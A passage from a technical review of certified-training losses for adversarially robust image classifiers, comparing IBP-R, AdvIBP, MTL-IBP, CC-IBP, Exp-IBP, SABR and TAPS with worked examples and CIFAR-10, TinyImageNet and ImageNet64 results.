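De Palma and several of the same colleagues had earlier proposed IBP-R, a method without a verified loss, in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). IBP-R trains on attacks over a region much larger than the target box and adds a penalty that makes the network easier to verify with branch-and-bound.

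The penalty comes from the way the verifier treats an undecided ReLU. Suppose the input of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its area is −l·u/2. The verifier, built on a fast solver called β-CROWN, replaces the ReLU with this triangle, so a smaller triangle means tighter bounds. With intervals from IBP, the loss has the form

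L(x_adv) + ρ · Σ ½ · max(−l_j, 0) · max(u_j, 0),

where the sum runs over the hidden ReLUs and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

A ReLU that never changes sign within the box has a triangle of zero area, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty depends on the interval's position as well as its width. The interval [−1, 1] has area 0.5, while [−0.1, 1.9] is just as wide and has area 0.095. The second interval's width would still increase IBP's verified loss, but branch-and-bound barely needs to split that neuron.

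IBP-R doesn't meet the definition at either end of ρ's range. With ρ = 0, it gives an adversarial loss over the larger region, which can exceed the worst-case loss over the target box. As ρ grows, the total grows without limit. In the example network, the penalty also doesn't depend on a and b, the weights that matter, because they come after the ReLUs and don't affect the triangles. Only the adversarial loss could shrink b.

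In the results that De Palma and colleagues collected, IBP-R certifies 62.03% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255 but only 27.55% at 8/255, where plain IBP reaches 34.97%. This fits the design of IBP-R, which trains networks to be verified with branch-and-bound. Branch-and-bound can make up for loose bounds when the box is small, but at larger radii it runs out of time on too many images, and these networks are hard to certify any other way.

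### AdvIBP: an optimiser that chooses the weights

The closest predecessor of MTL-IBP is in Fan and Li's *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020). They saw that the clean loss is a loose lower bound on the worst-case loss and replaced it with the adversarial loss, so that training would squeeze the worst-case loss between a lower and an upper bound. They also considered a weighted sum of the adversarial and verified losses but rejected it.

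Their main objection was that the two losses compete. Increasing a network weight may raise the correct class's lead at the attack point but also widen the intervals, so a step that helps one loss harms the other. A fixed weighted sum does not account for this. They also wanted to eliminate the hand-made schedules used by Gowal and colleagues and in CROWN-IBP.

Methods that set the weights automatically can bias the gradient. Suppose the gradient is 1 on one batch of images and 3 on another, and the method weights each gradient by 1 divided by its size. The weighted gradient averages 1, but the average weight (2/3) times the average gradient (2) is 4/3. The two differ because the weight depends on the same random batch as the gradient. Fan and Li avoided this bias by computing the weights only from earlier batches. Their bias argument doesn't apply to a constant α, which doesn't depend on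 the batch. It doesn't apply to Exp-IBP either. The weights in Exp-IBP's gradient vary from image to image, but the result is the exact gradient of a loss defined in advance.

AdvIBP, their method, combines the gradients as follows.

1. It keeps running averages of the past adversarial gradients, of the past verified gradients, and of their lengths.
2. If the two average gradients point in broadly the same direction (a positive dot product), it steps along the line that bisects the angle between them.
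3. If they conflict and the attack is strong, it follows the adversarial gradient after removing the part that would raise the verified loss.
4. If they conflict and the attack is weak, it follows the verified gradient after removing the part that would raise the adversarial loss.

The table gives an example of each of the three cases using two-dimensional gradients, assuming that the running averages equal the current gradients. Training moves the weights against the combined gradient, so a loss falls when its gradient has a positive dot product with the combined gradient.

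| Case | Adversarial gradient | Verified gradient | Weight on adversarial | Weight on verified | Combined gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 1.5 | 0.3 | (2.4, 1.2) |
| Conflict, strong attack | (1, 0) | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0.12 | (0.64, 0.48) |
| Conflict, weak attack | (1, 0) | (−3, 4) | 3 | 1 | (0, 4) |

In the conflicting cases, adding the gradients with equal weights gives (−2, 4), and a step against that raises the adversarial loss, as Fan and Li said can happen. A smaller constant weight would avoid this here. Any α between 0.107 and 0.25 gives a step that raises neither loss, and AdvIBP's two rules for conflict give the two ends of that range. But the range moves during training, so a constant α may fall outside it at some steps.

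AdvIBP's guarantee is also weaker than the table suggests. When the attack is weak, Fan and Li add half the square of the verified loss V as a regulariser. Its gradient is V times the verified gradient, so the weight on the verified gradient becomes 1 + V and the adversarial loss can rise after all. They also acknowledge that the IBP loss is not guaranteed to converge when the gradients conflict.

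To judge whether an attack is strong, AdvIBP uses a score called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With g the gradient of the loss at the attack point with respect to the input, the score is

ε · Σ|g_j| − Σ (x_adv − x)_j · g_j.

The score is zero when the attack point already sits in the corner of the box that the gradient points to, and AdvIBP treats a low score as a sign of a strong attack. But the score is only a local test. On the example network, the attack stuck at x = 1 scores zero because the gradient there points further right, even though the attack missed the worst point. When the gradients conflict, AdvIBP would therefore favour the adversarial gradient on the kind of image where that gradient is misleading.

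The threshold for counting an attack as "strong" falls linearly to zero during training. Almost any attack qualifies early on, so the adversarial loss takes priority. Few qualify later, so the verified loss takes over. Fan and Li removed the hand-made weight schedule, but the falling threshold still shifts training from the adversarial loss to the verified loss on a schedule.

### A constant weight against the special optimiser

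Fan and Li compared AdvIBP with a baseline that fixed both weights at 1, which makes its loss twice that of MTL-IBP at α = 0.5. AdvIBP lowered the share of images that IBP could not certify by 9.1% to 31.9%, but took 12% to 18% longer to train. According to De Palma and colleagues, the equal-weight baseline certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with IBP. AdvIBP's best network certified 33.43%, so on those numbers its special optimiser was well worth using.

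De Palma and colleagues then ran MTL-IBP at α = 0.5 on the same benchmark and certified 34.61% with IBP. This is the same mixture as the old baseline, but the result is 8.4 percentage points better and slightly better than AdvIBP's, so equal weights were not what held the baseline back.

De Palma and colleagues suspect two causes. One is stage-wise training, which Fan and Li shared with COLT, a 2020 method by Balunović and Vechev. COLT first trains the whole network against attacks on the image, then freezes the first layer and trains the rest against attacks on that layer's output, and so on through the network. COLT certified only 27.50% at 8/255, close to the baseline's figure. The other is that Fan and Li did their experiments before Shi and colleagues' initialisation and regularisation existed.

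This is a belief, not an experimental result, and Fan and Li's appendix gives some reason to doubt the first half of it. They measured AdvIBP's certified error after each stage and found that the stages helped, mostly in the first two layers. The baseline might have reacted differently, but the initialisation, the regulariser and BatchNorm look like the better explanation. Fan and Li's largest network has nearly the same layers as CNN7, but no BatchNorm. More computing time doesn't explain the gap, because they trained for 3,200 epochs per stage on CIFAR-10, against about 260 epochs in total for MTL-IBP at this radius.

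Two 2022 studies of multi-task learning had reached a similar conclusion about other problems. Kurin and colleagues found that minimising the plain sum of the task losses, with standard single-task regularisation and stabilisation, matched specialised multi-task optimisers. Xin and colleagues found that such optimisers did no better than a weighted sum with well-tuned weights. MTL-IBP's results against AdvIBP are consistent with both findings. But nobody in this exchange tested AdvIBP's optimiser with the newer recipe, so it might still help there.

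In theory, a weighted sum with a constant α is known to miss some trade-offs between the two losses. Suppose training could produce three networks whose adversarial and verified losses are (0.2, 2.0), (1.2, 1.2) and (2.0, 0.2). None of them beats another on both losses. But the middle network's weighted sum is 1.2 for every α, and at least one of the other two always scores 1.1 or less, so no constant α selects the middle one. An optimiser that changes its weights during training could in principle settle on it. The comparisons between AdvIBP and MTL-IBP don't test whether this situation arises with real networks.

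### The 2026 case for bringing the schedules back

Shi and colleagues seemed to have settled the question by keeping the weight on the clean loss at zero throughout training. Kaulen and colleagues revisited it with an automatic search over training settings, for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The search allowed the weight to start anywhere between 0 and 1 and fall during the ramp-up, or to stay at zero throughout. None of the settings they list for CIFAR-10 keeps the weight at zero.

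They then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting accounts for. The starting and final clean weights were among the most important settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP on every benchmark. They concluded that the transition from clean to verified loss is crucial for CROWN-IBP and that researchers should not have dropped it.

The table gives the clean weights at the two ends of the range of trade-offs they found on CIFAR-10. In their search, the final weight is a fraction of the starting one, and the table is based on the assumption that their published values follow the same rule.

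| Method | Radius | Clean weight, best standard accuracy | Clean weight, best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.26 → 0.18 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.96 → 0.72 | 0.71 → 0.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.56 |

The clean loss remains part of the objective throughout training. In seven of the eight cases its weight is still about a half or more when the ramp-up ends, and the network trains on that mixture for the rest of the run. The weight also changes less than the word "transition" suggests, by less than 0.1 in three cases. The two columns differ most in the level of the weight, which is higher where standard accuracy is higher. This level works much as α does in MTL-IBP.

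The evidence is strong that dropping the clean loss was a mistake, but weaker that its weight has to change during training. A search over a continuous range will almost never land on an exactly constant weight, even if a constant works just as well. A direct test would compare the best constant weight with the best schedule, which the importance scores don't do. The accuracy gains don't isolate the effect of the schedule either, because the search also changed the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of the ramp-up. At 8/255, it found an IBP network with 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, against 48.94% and 34.97% for Shi and colleagues' version.

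The evidence is clearer on CROWN-IBP's other schedule, the shift towards IBP bounds, and the best setting depends on the radius. At 8/255, the best settings reduced β to nearly zero, as Zhang and colleagues had done. At 2/255, they kept β between 0.87 and 1, so the network trained on the tighter bounds to the end.

For MTL-IBP, the same search kept α constant within each run, so it did not directly test a schedule for α. It allowed up to five epochs of training on the clean loss before the ramp-up, while earlier work had used at most one. At 2/255, the best MTL-IBP settings used four or five of these epochs, and Kaulen and colleagues credit the extra epochs with part of the improvement over earlier results.

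## The view that the range of a loss matters more than its form

De Palma and colleagues argue that a training loss succeeds when one coefficient can set it at the right point between the adversarial loss and the verified loss, and that the formula combining the two matters much less. In the first version of their paper (May 2023), they said that a loss should be able to match the tightness of the verifier that checks the network after training. In the 2024 version, they stressed the range of trade-offs that the coefficient covers and presented its importance as a hypothesis.

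### Why the right point moves

Matching the worst-case loss may not be the best goal for a mixed loss, because a network trained on exactly that loss might be robust but impossible to certify if the proof requires solving the intractable worst-case problem exactly. A mix too close to the adversarial loss leaves the network with real weaknesses, while one too close to the verified loss reduces standard accuracy. The best compromise depends on the perturbation radius, the data and the verifier.

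The values of α that worked on CIFAR-10 fit this argument. De Palma and colleagues tuned α on held-out images for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, where the box-size coefficient λ takes the place of α in SABR. At a radius of 2/255 they chose 0.01, 0.007 and 0.01 respectively. At 8/255 they chose 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which are 40 to 50 times larger.

The next table gives the certified accuracy of their CC-IBP networks under three verifiers. The middle column uses the better of the IBP and CROWN bounds, and the last adds branch-and-bound.

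| Benchmark | IBP (%) | IBP or CROWN (%) | With branch-and-bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05 | 23.58 | 26.39 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.92 | 10.64 | 11.87 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, IBP certifies none of the CIFAR-10 images but branch-and-bound certifies nearly 64% of them, so training only had to push the network slightly towards tight intervals. At 8/255, branch-and-bound adds little more than one percentage point, so whether the network can be verified depends almost entirely on training. A loss fixed near either the adversarial or the verified end of the range would suit only one of these cases.

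### The benchmark comparison

The table below compares the results that De Palma and colleagues published in 2024 with the best they could find in earlier work. Each cell contains standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. STAPS combines SABR's small box with an attack on the output of an intermediate layer. SortNet replaces the usual layers with sorting operations that limit how fast the scores can change.

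| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 19.62 / 11.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 20.15 / 12.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 | – |
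| SABR | 79.89 / 63.28 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.97 / 21.36 | – |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |
| IBP-R | 80.46 / 62.03 | 52.74 / 27.55 | – | – |
| IBP | 68.06 / 56.18 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.40 / 19.92 | 15.96 / 6.13 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 | 16.23 / 8.73 |
| AdvIBP | 59.39 / 48.34 | 47.14 / 33.43 | – | – |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | – | – |

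The earlier results come from different papers, and not all were obtained on the same network. For instance, some of the SABR and IBP figures come from reruns by Mao and colleagues (2024) on networks wider than CNN7.

The two CIFAR-10 columns contain the best evidence for the hypothesis. IBP-R and COLT do well only at 2/255, and plain IBP comes close to the leading ReLU networks only at 8/255. The three new losses do well at both radii, as do SABR and STAPS, and all five can be tuned closer to an attack or to a bound.

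On CIFAR-10 the new losses barely improve on SABR and STAPS. CC-IBP certifies half a point more than SABR at 2/255, and MTL-IBP certifies 0.31 points more than SABR at 8/255. The gap is much larger on TinyImageNet, where CC-IBP beats STAPS by 9.63 points of standard accuracy and 4.23 points of certified accuracy. A better verifier does not explain this gap, because each of the three losses certifies at least 22.96% of the images using only IBP and CROWN bounds, while STAPS certifies 22.16% with its full verifier.

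SortNet leads at 8/255 with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is almost five points above that of any ReLU network in the table. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about how to train a given network, because SortNet changes the network itself. But at this radius, moving from plain IBP to the best mixture adds only 0.47 points of certified accuracy, while changing the architecture adds 5.42. SortNet is well behind the new losses on the other three benchmarks.

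On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, CC-IBP reaches 98.43% certified accuracy, and plain IBP reaches 98.23% on a network four times as wide. At 0.3, MTL-IBP reaches 93.62%, plain IBP reaches 93.35%, again on the wider network, and SABR is highest at 93.85%. These results provide hardly any evidence about which loss is better.

### Retuning SABR

De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves to test whether the large gap on TinyImageNet meant that the new formulas were better than SABR's. Müller and colleagues, who introduced SABR in 2023, had used λ = 0.4, which makes the small box 40% as wide as the full one, and an ℓ1 coefficient of 10⁻⁶. De Palma and colleagues chose a box only 1% as wide and an ℓ1 coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same settings they used for CC-IBP.

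| Loss on TinyImageNet | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, original settings | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| SABR, retuned | 38.68 | 25.85 |
| CC-IBP | 38.61 | 26.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.71 | 26.18 |

Retuning raised SABR's standard accuracy by 9.83 points and its certified accuracy by 5.39. This brought SABR within about half a point of CC-IBP on both measures, so nearly all of the new formula's apparent advantage came from the settings. On ImageNet64, SABR reached 20.33% standard and 12.39% certified accuracy, both slightly better than CC-IBP and MTL-IBP.

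SABR reaches a point between the adversarial and verified losses by shrinking IBP's box instead of averaging an attack with a bound, yet the two approaches gave almost the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the form of the loss matters little.

However, the retuning changed both λ and the ℓ1 coefficient, so we don't know how much of the 5.39 points came from each. The new ℓ1 coefficient is 50 times larger than the original and is unrelated to the range of the loss. A run with the small λ and the original ℓ1 coefficient would separate the two effects.

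MTL-IBP's results also improved between the two versions of the paper. In May 2023, De Palma and colleagues reported that it beat the best earlier results on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 by 1.98 to 3.92 points. In the 2024 table, its lead over STAPS on TinyImageNet is 8.58 points of standard accuracy and 3.93 of certified accuracy. The formula did not change, so the extra gain probably came from the training settings.

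De Palma and colleagues also compared the losses on CIFAR-10, tuning each the same way. They picked α using losses measured on held-out training images, retrained on the full training set, and only then evaluated on the test images. Many published figures come from tuning directly on the test set, including their own SABR results on the two larger datasets.

| Loss | 2/255: α | 2/255: standard / certified (%) | 8/255: α | 8/255: standard / certified (%) |
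|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
| SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 | 0.4 | 57.23 / 33.47 |

At 2/255 the three losses are within 0.7 points of each other on both standard and certified accuracy, and SABR does better than the 79.24% and 62.84% its designers had reported. At 8/255, MTL-IBP and SABR are again close, while CC-IBP has about 3.5 points less standard accuracy and 1.3 to 1.6 points more certified accuracy. CC-IBP seems to be at a different point on a similar trade-off, although one network per loss isn't enough to confirm that.

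De Palma and colleagues take the result at 2/255 as a sign that SABR's success comes from its adjustable range. Müller and colleagues had attributed it to SABR's small box, which they hoped would contain the worst input. But the attack searched a radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie entirely outside the target region, and SABR still performed well.

### Training time and random variation

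If the form of the loss matters little, the best choice is the form that trains fastest. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues measured a training time of about 4.9 hours for CC-IBP. The published times are about 39 hours for STAPS and 147 hours for AdvIBP. These times come from different hardware, so the ratios are rough. Hardware alone probably doesn't explain the eightfold gap with STAPS, but it could explain the smaller gap at 8/255, where CC-IBP took 4.8 hours and STAPS took 7.5.

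Much of the training time comes from the attack. CC-IBP used eight PGD steps at 2/255. With a single FGSM step, training took 3 hours instead of 4.9, and certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 62.94%. With no attack, training took 2.6 hours. The new losses use a single-step attack on the other benchmarks, except in the repeated runs that test stronger attacks. Plain IBP is still faster at 8/255, taking 2.6 hours against 4.8.

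Small gaps in the benchmark table may also be due to chance, because training uses random initial weights and a random image order. De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP and MTL-IBP four times each on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Loss | Standard accuracy: mean (range) | Certified accuracy: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 54.04 (53.71–54.23) | 35.06 (34.73–35.34) |
| MTL-IBP | 53.77 (53.35–54.18) | 35.25 (35.05–35.44) |

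The MTL-IBP network in the benchmark table has the highest certified accuracy and the lowest standard accuracy of its four runs. Its lead of 0.17 points over CC-IBP in certified accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 0.18 for MTL-IBP and 0.29 for CC-IBP. SABR's published 35.13% falls within the range of both methods. The differences in the table are too small to rank these losses by certified accuracy at this radius.

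Plain IBP's 34.97% also lies within CC-IBP's range, so the benefit of mixing at 8/255 is almost entirely in standard accuracy, where the mixtures lead by more than four points. They did not repeat the runs at 2/255 or on the larger datasets. The nine-point gaps on TinyImageNet are far too large to be this kind of noise, but the half-point gap between CC-IBP and SABR at 2/255 could be.

### Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64

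The ImageNet64 results seem to contradict the idea that form matters little. Exp-IBP has 22.73% standard accuracy and 13.30% certified accuracy, more than two points and about one point higher, respectively, than each of the other expressive losses. If all of these losses can reach the same trade-offs, Exp-IBP should not be better on both measures.

Exp-IBP's lead over CC-IBP and MTL-IBP may depend on which values of α the researchers verified. Lowering α usually raises standard accuracy. Certified accuracy rises at first, because the network becomes more accurate, and then falls, because the network becomes too hard to verify. A network trained with too high an α can gain on both measures when α is lowered. If CC-IBP and MTL-IBP were trained with α above the value where their certified accuracy peaks, Exp-IBP would beat them on both measures simply because its α was closer to its own peak.

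The certified accuracy from IBP alone is weak evidence for this. It is 0.92% for CC-IBP, 1.41% for MTL-IBP and 0.19% for Exp-IBP, which suggests that the Exp-IBP network is closer to the adversarial end. The evidence is weak because the same pattern appears on TinyImageNet, where Exp-IBP has no clear lead.

Finding the best α takes a long time. Training one CC-IBP network on ImageNet64 takes about 90 hours, and verifying a thousand images one after another takes 500 hours if each reaches the verifier's limit of 1,800 seconds. A researcher who has time to verify only a few networks may find the best α for one loss but miss it for another.

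Exp-IBP could still have a real advantage here, because the verified loss can become very large with 1,000 classes and Exp-IBP reduces the influence of such losses. Verifying CC-IBP and MTL-IBP networks trained with lower values of α would help decide between the two explanations.

### Whether a loss has to be expressive

The experiments support the claim that the choice among expressive losses matters little, except possibly on ImageNet64. The stronger claim, that expressivity is essential for good results, has much less support.

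The main gap in these comparisons is that nobody tuned a non-expressive loss as carefully as the expressive ones. The results for CROWN-IBP, AdvIBP and COLT come from older papers with older training recipes. New settings alone raised SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than five points, and SABR was already expressive before the change. Some of the older methods might gain as much. Expressivity is also not sufficient for the best results, because SABR's range already included the better setting and its designers had not used it.

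All the expressive losses in the comparison also share a training pipeline. They use the CNN7 architecture, the initialisation and regulariser of Shi and colleagues, an ℓ1 penalty, an attack for the adversarial loss and IBP for the verified loss. Any of these could explain part of their success. The older methods differ from them in several of these ways at once, so the benchmark table can't isolate the effect of expressivity.

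IBP-R fits the stronger claim least well. It isn't expressive, but at 2/255 its certified accuracy is 0.38 points higher than Exp-IBP's and only 1.75 points lower than CC-IBP's. IBP-R's collapse at 8/255 suggests that a method needs access to something like the IBP loss when the radius is large, but not that it must also be able to reach a pure adversarial loss or move between the two monotonically.

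The definition of an expressive loss is stricter than the results require. If α in MTL-IBP were restricted to values between 0.001 and 0.9, the family would never reach the adversarial loss or the verified loss, so it wouldn't be expressive. But it would still contain every MTL-IBP network in the CIFAR-10 retuning, where the best values of α were 0.007 and 0.3, and it would give the same accuracies. The family only needs to include good settings for the problem at hand, and including both ends is a convenient way to make sure that it does.

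Put that way, the hypothesis is almost trivially true, because a family of losses that includes the best setting will do at least as well as one that leaves it out, provided someone finds that setting. The more interesting result is that one coefficient was enough in the experiments. A good loss might have needed separate adjustments for the size of the box, the tightness of the bounds and the layer at which the attack starts. STAPS has adjustments of this kind, and CC-IBP matched or beat it on every benchmark they share.

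The choice of loss at the lower end of the range also matters. De Palma and colleagues trained networks with CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, using the unperturbed image in place of the attack point, and raised α to make them easier to verify.

| Loss | Radius | With attack: standard / certified (%) | Without attack: standard / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 82.12 / 38.80 |
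| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 81.22 / 36.09 |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 57.95 / 33.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.62 / 33.62 |

At 2/255, dropping the attack lowers certified accuracy by 25 to 27 points. This is the closest the experiments come to a controlled test, because the network, the pipeline and the formula stay the same. But the attack-free loss also counts as expressive if an unchanged image is treated as a very weak attack. In that case, a loss can be expressive and still do badly because its lower end is too far below the worst case. If the lower end has to be a real attack, the result favours expressivity. The researchers published only one setting per case, and a higher α might have recovered some of the lost certified accuracy.

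At 8/255 the attack hardly matters. CC-IBP without an attack gains 4.24 points of standard accuracy and loses 2.06 points of certified accuracy. This puts it very near the retuned MTL-IBP and SABR networks, whose standard and certified accuracies are 57.15 / 33.84 and 57.23 / 33.47. The later search by Kaulen and colleagues is consistent with this. Their best mixture of the clean loss and the IBP loss came within a point of MTL-IBP's benchmark result on both measures.

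The enlarged attack box at 2/255 also means that the loss doesn't strictly satisfy the definition, because the adversarial loss can then exceed the verified loss. In practice the adversarial loss probably stayed lower on most images, because IBP's bounds on these networks were so loose that they certified no images. Still, this loss gave the best certified accuracy on this benchmark.

A direct test of the stronger claim would compare CC-IBP with a non-expressive loss, using the same pipeline, number of tuning runs and verifier for both. Two candidates are IBP-R with a wider range of penalty strengths and the adversarial loss plus the ForwAbs penalty, which also has a single coefficient. If either matched CC-IBP at both radii, the adjustable coefficient would matter more than the two end points in the definition.

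## The view that a loss should estimate the worst case closely

The SABR and STAPS papers argue that these methods succeed because certified training works best when the loss is close to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that the closest estimate usually didn't give the best network, although their evidence is much stronger at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255.

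### The argument for a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, start from the familiar problem that IBP's loss is too high and tighter bounds are harder to train on. They still use IBP, but they bound the loss only over a small box around a bad point found by an attack, instead of over the whole region. IBP's errors grow less over a small box, and if the box contains the worst input, or one nearly as bad, the bound is a good estimate of the worst-case loss.

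SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", computes its loss on each image as follows.

1. Run PGD in the full box of radius ε around the image x to get an attack point x_adv.
2. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λ·ε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack point inwards just far enough for the small box to fit inside the full one: x′ = clip(x_adv, x − (ε − τ), x + (ε − τ)).
4. Run IBP over the box with centre x′ and radius τ to get a lower bound w_i on each logit difference.
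5. Put those bounds into the cross-entropy formula:

SABR = log(1 + Σ exp(−w_i)).

The small box always contains the attack point, and the box for a larger λ contains the box for a smaller one. The bounds w_i therefore never rise as λ grows, and the loss never falls. The loss equals the adversarial loss at λ = 0, where the box is just the attack point, and the verified loss at λ = 1, where the box is the full region. De Palma and colleagues use these facts to prove that SABR is expressive. The two groups agree on what λ does, since Müller and colleagues had already described their loss as an interpolation between adversarial and certified training, but they disagree about why an intermediate value works.

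Müller and colleagues also argue that shrinking the box reduces IBP's error more than proportionally. A linear layer scales an interval's radius by a fixed factor, but a ReLU doesn't. In certifiably trained networks, more ReLUs are off than on. A ReLU whose input interval is centred on −0.5 outputs exactly zero until the radius passes 0.5, so a wide box gives nonzero output intervals to many neurons that a narrow box leaves at zero. They prove that when negative centres are more common than positive ones, the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius. Suppose three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest evenly between 0 and 1. Their formula gives an average output radius of 0.25r + 0.125r² for an input radius r up to 1. Cutting r from 1 to 0.1 cuts the output radius from 0.375 to 0.026, a 14-fold reduction rather than a 10-fold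 one. The effect compounds over CNN7's six ReLU layers.

The SABR paper checked the estimates on a network small enough for an exact solver, with two convolutional layers and one linear layer, using 100 MNIST digits and a radius of 0.1. On average, SABR's bounds were closer to the true worst case than IBP's bounds or those of a PGD attack much stronger than the one SABR uses. The paper notes that SABR's bounds often missed the true worst case, so it claims only that SABR approximates the worst case better than either extreme.

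On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they compared the gradients of the IBP and SABR losses with the gradient of the clean loss, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. The similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, so SABR training conflicts less with standard accuracy. This doesn't favour their explanation over De Palma's, because moving any mixed loss towards the attack should have a similar effect.

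### SABR on the example network

In the example network, the attack that starts at x = 0.3 gets stuck at x = 1, so the small box runs from 1 − 2λ to 1. IBP's lower bound on z over that box is 1 − 1.5·max(0, 2λ − 1).

| λ | Small box | Bound on z | SABR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | [0.5, 1] | 1 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | [0, 1] | 1 | 0.313 |
| 2/3 | [−0.33, 1] | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.75 | [−0.5, 1] | 0.25 | 0.576 |
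| 1 | [−1, 1] | −0.5 | 0.974 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the box stays on one side of zero, where IBP makes no error, so the loss equals the adversarial loss. Above 0.5, IBP again allows both ReLUs to be on at once, so the bound drops.

At λ = 2/3 the SABR loss equals the worst-case loss because two errors happen to cancel, not for the reason that Müller and colleagues give. The attack missed the worst input, x = −1, and the box doesn't contain it. The lowest value of z inside the box is 1, so IBP's bound of 0.5 is too low by 0.5, which is also the size of the attack's error. In this example, no λ below 1 gives a box that contains the worst input, because the attack went to the wrong end.

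If the attack ends at x = −1 instead, the bound is 0.5 − max(0, 2λ − 1), and the loss equals the worst-case loss for every λ up to 0.5. The gradient is also correct, with 0 for the harmless weight a and 0.378 for the weight b, which determines the worst case. The small-box argument is about this case, where the attack finds the worst point and IBP makes no error around it.

For λ of at least 0.5, SABR on this network is identical to CC-IBP with α = 2λ − 1, whichever end the attack reaches. On larger networks they differ but have a similar form. Both subtract a correction from the logit difference u_i at the attack point. CC-IBP subtracts α times the gap between u_i and IBP's bound over the full box, while SABR subtracts the whole gap between u_i and IBP's bound over a smaller box.

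### Attacks inside the network: TAPS and STAPS

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which splits the network in two. IBP carries the full box through the first layers and gives an interval for every neuron at the split. PGD then searches inside those intervals for the values on which the remaining layers do worst, with a separate search for each wrong class. The intervals include combinations of values that no input produces, which pushes the estimate up, while PGD can miss the worst combination, which pushes it down. TAPS is designed so that these two errors cancel. Because PGD returns a point instead of a bound, the first layers would normally get no gradient from it. To train them, a "gradient connector" passes the gradient at that point to whichever end of the interval is nearer, with less weight the further away that end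 is. COLT had no such link, so it couldn't train both parts together. STAPS is TAPS with SABR's small box in place of the full one.

The example network shows how the errors can cancel. Suppose the network is split just before the two ReLUs, where IBP gives the interval [−1, 1] for both x and −x and treats them as independent. If PGD starts with both values positive, it pushes both to 1 and finds z = −0.5, the same value IBP gives. If a value starts negative, its ReLU is off, so its gradient is zero and it never moves. Depending on the starting signs, the search ends with z equal to −0.5, 1, 0.5 or 2, each equally likely. The corresponding losses are 0.974, 0.313, 0.474 and 0.127. Their average is 0.472, very close to the worst-case loss of 0.474, but this is a coincidence, since only one of the four searches gives the right loss.

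Mao and colleagues measured the errors in these estimates with an exact solver on a small network trained on MNIST. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's, and TAPS's errors also varied less. Standard and certified accuracy both rose from IBP to SABR to TAPS. This is the best direct evidence that a closer estimate gives a better network.

The same order did not hold on CNN7. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS reached 75.09% standard and 61.56% certified accuracy, while SABR reached 79.24% and 62.84%. At 8/255, TAPS reached 49.76% and 35.10%, and SABR 52.38% and 35.13%. TAPS had higher certified accuracy than SABR on MNIST and TinyImageNet, but by less than half a point, and its standard accuracy was lower on every benchmark. Nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss on CNN7, so TAPS may not have estimated it more closely than SABR did.

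Mao and colleagues multiplied the TAPS loss by the IBP loss instead of training on the TAPS loss alone. In most runs, they gave the TAPS gradient five times the weight of the IBP gradient. With that weighting, the network's parameters move in the same direction as under Exp-IBP at α = 1/6 with the TAPS loss in place of the adversarial loss, except that their method averages both losses over the batch before multiplying. So their method also mixes the verified loss with a lower loss, using an adjustable weight.

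Their test on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 shows how much the IBP loss contributes.
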